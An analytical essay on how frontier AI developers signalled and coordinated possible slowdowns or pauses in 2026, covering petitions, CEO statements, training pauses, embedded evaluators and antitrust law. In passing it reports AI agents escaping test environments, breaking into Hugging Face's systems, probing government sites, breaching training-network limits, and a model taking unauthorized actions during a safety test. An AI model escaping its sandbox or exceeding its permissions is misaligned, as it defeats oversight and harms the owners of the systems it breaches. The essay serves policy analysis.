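In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, both said they would prefer a slower pace. Anthropic made a more definite offer in June in an essay by its in-house institute, which Felstead (2026) examines in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The pause would also require well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms and to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

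An offer of this kind cannot start a slowdown by itself. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to pause if the other verifiably does. If they keep their promises, they will either both pause or both continue, the same two outcomes as in the toy game when everyone knows θ. Someone still has to go first or propose a date. The promises make going first safer, as long as the company that pauses first believes the other's promise and the other can verify the pause.

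On 14 July Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release. On the 24th Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open AI models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On the 28th employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition to Washington. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explains that they wanted the option to slow down later, in case AI began to speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

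*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, signed the petition, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, said that the statement helped to establish common knowledge. The number of signatures was also an endogenous public signal, since anyone could watch it pass 1,134 and then 1,200. It made it common knowledge that many people inside the companies wanted the option to slow down.

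It was still unclear whether any company would use that option. OpenAI had backed both the open-models letter and the petition within a week, and The Next Web treats the two as opposite cases. A company could consistently support both, but rivals could not tell from its support how fast it was training its next model.

### Nine hours on 12 September

On 9 September Pachocki said that developers might need to slow down because automated research was advancing and monitoring was becoming less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Two days later Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

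Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m. but said the details needed working through. Berkowitz (2026), who reported these times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, added that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

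The replies came so quickly that each looks like a response to the one before, but most contained little news. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI had also published its own call for mandatory national safety requirements days before Amodei's essay, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Hassabis had favoured a slower pace since January. Musk's reply was the surprise, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

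By that evening, leaders of four of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use had publicly backed pacing. If all four had acted on their statements, 80% of those developers would have been slowing down.

### How far Amodei proposed to slow

Amodei's essay sets out three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its offices and systems so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would keep building stronger models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

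Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep their pace whatever the Americans do. If American developers run at half speed, they use up the lead in a year, and at four-fifths speed in two and a half years. Either way, if they return to full speed once the lead is gone, they reach any given capability at most six months later than they otherwise would have.

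Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By this reasoning, democratic countries could gain a year by themselves only if they led by a year, or if Chinese developers slowed when American ones did. Chinese developers might slow somewhat if they learn from the leader's methods, as the follower does in Gan's model. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for both talks with China and continued limits on chip exports, which lengthen the lead if they work.

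### What rivals could see of the pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Outside reports differ on when the pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts it in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI was pausing work and slowing its upcoming model Astra.

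OpenAI published its own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on 18 August. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Nolan describes a two-week pause of some training in August. These accounts may refer to different stages of one slowdown, and a rival that relied on the press could not have known when the slowdown started or how much training it covered.

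Anthropic's pause was even harder to see. At the start of September, the company disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies had probably stopped some training for part of August, but the public knew about only one of the pauses at the time.

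OpenAI paused for the second time because an AI agent got past the network limits of its training environment on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused the training and evaluation of its newest models. Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which would mean the public learned of it five days after it began, with six days left. Condon writes that OpenAI decided to pause on the 25th, which would mean that it announced the pause within hours and that the pause lasted about six days.

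| Step | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security | From April | About 1 September |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models | Several weeks after late July | About 1 September |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks, in July or August | Between 7 and 18 August |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its newest models | 20 September to 1 October | 25 September |
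| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September |

In every case the public learned of the step from the company or the press. Rivals would have noticed no change in OpenAI's products in September, because ChatGPT and its paid service for other companies' software kept running. Its demand for chips might have misled them, since earlier that month OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because the newly launched Astra was straining its computing capacity, as Siddiqui reported.

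### Whether anyone followed

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press article written eight days after the September pause began, mentions no rival that had slowed in response. This is weak evidence that none did, because a reporter would also have missed Anthropic's summer pause until the company disclosed it.

OpenAI's terms for ending its pause are a better reason to doubt that anyone followed. The company said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition did not depend on what its rivals did, so a rival could not have prolonged the pause by joining it. A rival therefore had less to gain from following than a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a competitor that stops never starts again.

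Later statements support the same conclusion. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Such a disadvantage would have been smaller if other developers had also paused.

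The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and the earlier one covered only part of its training. In September OpenAI lost a training run as well as time, since it said it would not restart the one in which the agent had escaped and would begin a new one with more safeguards. During that pause it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If OpenAI follows this, it could keep moving more slowly after the pause ends.

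A delayed launch is more visible than a training pause and costs revenue sooner. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

But OpenAI continued to launch systems. In early September, between its two pauses, it released Astra, whose cybersecurity abilities it had given as one reason for slowing in August. On 5 November, five weeks after the second pause ended, it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a system for cybersecurity work listed on its *Safety* page.

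Spending is harder to compare with the promises, because companies will not report their figures for October to December until 2027. Those figures may be a poor measure of pace anyway, since Anthropic spent heavily on compute in the same quarter it paused training.

The government did not ask for a slower pace either. Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. AI executives met at the White House on 29 September, and the meeting led to a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei's follow-up essay, the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators. Evaluators let outsiders see more of what a company does, but the company could still train as fast as before.

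### A shared fright

The companies may have paused because the same events alarmed them all, just as two depositors may leave a bank after hearing the same rumour. Each company attributed its pause to incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's incidents came to light in late July, around the time of the petition, so the dates don't show whether the incidents or the petition led to its pause. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the petition. But Nolan reports that the incidents had prompted the petition.

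The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter offers a rough comparison. It called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, which suggests that a visible count of signatures is not enough on its own. The incidents were the most obvious change by 2026, though the 2026 petition also came from the companies' own staff.

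Amodei gives the same explanation, writing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for developers to learn much from the extra time. Amodei had since changed position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted as a group. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

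The companies also faced the same politicians. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July, fears about cyberattacks had twice pushed federal officials into improvised regulation, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In September, 51 days before congressional elections, Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned days before Amodei's essay, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A company under these pressures could have decided to slow without knowing what any rival was doing.

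### Changed expectations

The evidence that one company influenced another is better on access for evaluators. In his reply of 12 September, Altman called Anthropic's commitment a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither the incidents nor the politicians account for OpenAI choosing the same measure within two and a half hours. On 16 November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI began working with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

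Amodei's follow-up essay describes another way such practices spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company thus learns privately, through job interviews, what it must do to compete for staff, and doesn't need to guess whether its rivals will do the same.

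Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a weakness here, because candidates may name a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic spreads racing in the same way, because trying to set a good example from the front gives others a reason to speed up.

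None of this tests for multiple equilibria. In Shurchkov's experiments, the announcements that changed behaviour contained no information about the game, whereas Amodei's essay described new dangers and made a commitment on Anthropic's behalf. If developers had slowed after reading it, they could have been responding to its arguments about risk rather than to a new belief about what others would do.

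### Cheap talk and Sacks's dare

Critics doubted that the companies meant what they said. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position does benefit the leader. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because only the supervisors have the threat of government penalties behind them.

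On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape regulation to suit themselves. He also suspected that the essay and its endorsements were an election-season stunt.

A developer that accepts the dare and slows down to its own disadvantage shows that it meant at least some of what it said. A refusal shows very little, because even a developer that sincerely wants a joint slowdown would keep racing if it expected the others to race.

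OpenAI accepted it in part. On 15 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing is not stopping. Within two weeks the company had paused training and delayed a model. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. These steps cost money, so they were not cheap talk. But each training pause responded to a specific failure, and a company afraid of another scandal might have paused anyway.

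The suspicion of an election stunt looks less plausible now, since the outside assessors started work at OpenAI about two weeks after the vote. Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because the kind of law both companies want would also bind their competitors.

Even messages that cost nothing to send can help players coordinate, as they did in Qu's experiment. The statements of 12 September could have helped the developers in the same way if they were playing a coordination game and only a lack of confidence in one another kept them from slowing down. But developers slowed too little for their rivals' responses to show whether they were playing such a game.

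### Competition law and moves without an agreement

Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Felstead explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or release products.

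A company could argue that the pause was for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding because they said it endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

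The most developed scheme for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In Felstead's account, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been studied and reduced to agreed thresholds. In the terms of the models above, the notice cuts the monitoring lag to almost nothing, and every developer learns at once that the others have the same reason to stop.

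The scheme's legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves. If each decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If they sign a formal agreement, they risk outright condemnation. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products. The commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence that an agreement exists.

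The remaining option is for a company to pause alone and in public. Felstead doubts that such pauses achieve much, and quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would change who leads without creating the wider discussion that is missing. But the pauses of 2026 were poor examples for rivals to follow, and a company could improve on them without an agreement. It could announce a pause on the day it starts, describe which work has stopped and let outside evaluators confirm it. OpenAI did part of this in September, though by its own dating it announced the pause several days after it began.

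The law is less clear about a public promise to stay paused for as long as rivals do, which might be the feature of a pause that does most to persuade them. Anthropic's June offer has a similar form. If a rival accepted such an offer by pausing, a plaintiff could argue that the two had publicly reached an agreement, and a court would have to decide whether they had.

Embedded evaluators might pass the information between companies instead. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and if it published what it saw, each company could learn about the other without any contact between them. If METR also triggered the pauses, it would become the shared auditor of the intermediate version. Publication would also come with some delay, because OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure periods.

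A law would remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by developers and for government measures to support monitoring and coordination. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that, without a law, they could spell out when courts should weigh a safety pause on its merits. Later in the autumn OpenAI proposed that developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared capability thresholds, but left the exact levels open. If the developers negotiated those levels among themselves, they would face the same legal question as with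 a joint pause, but each could publish its own threshold without an agreement.
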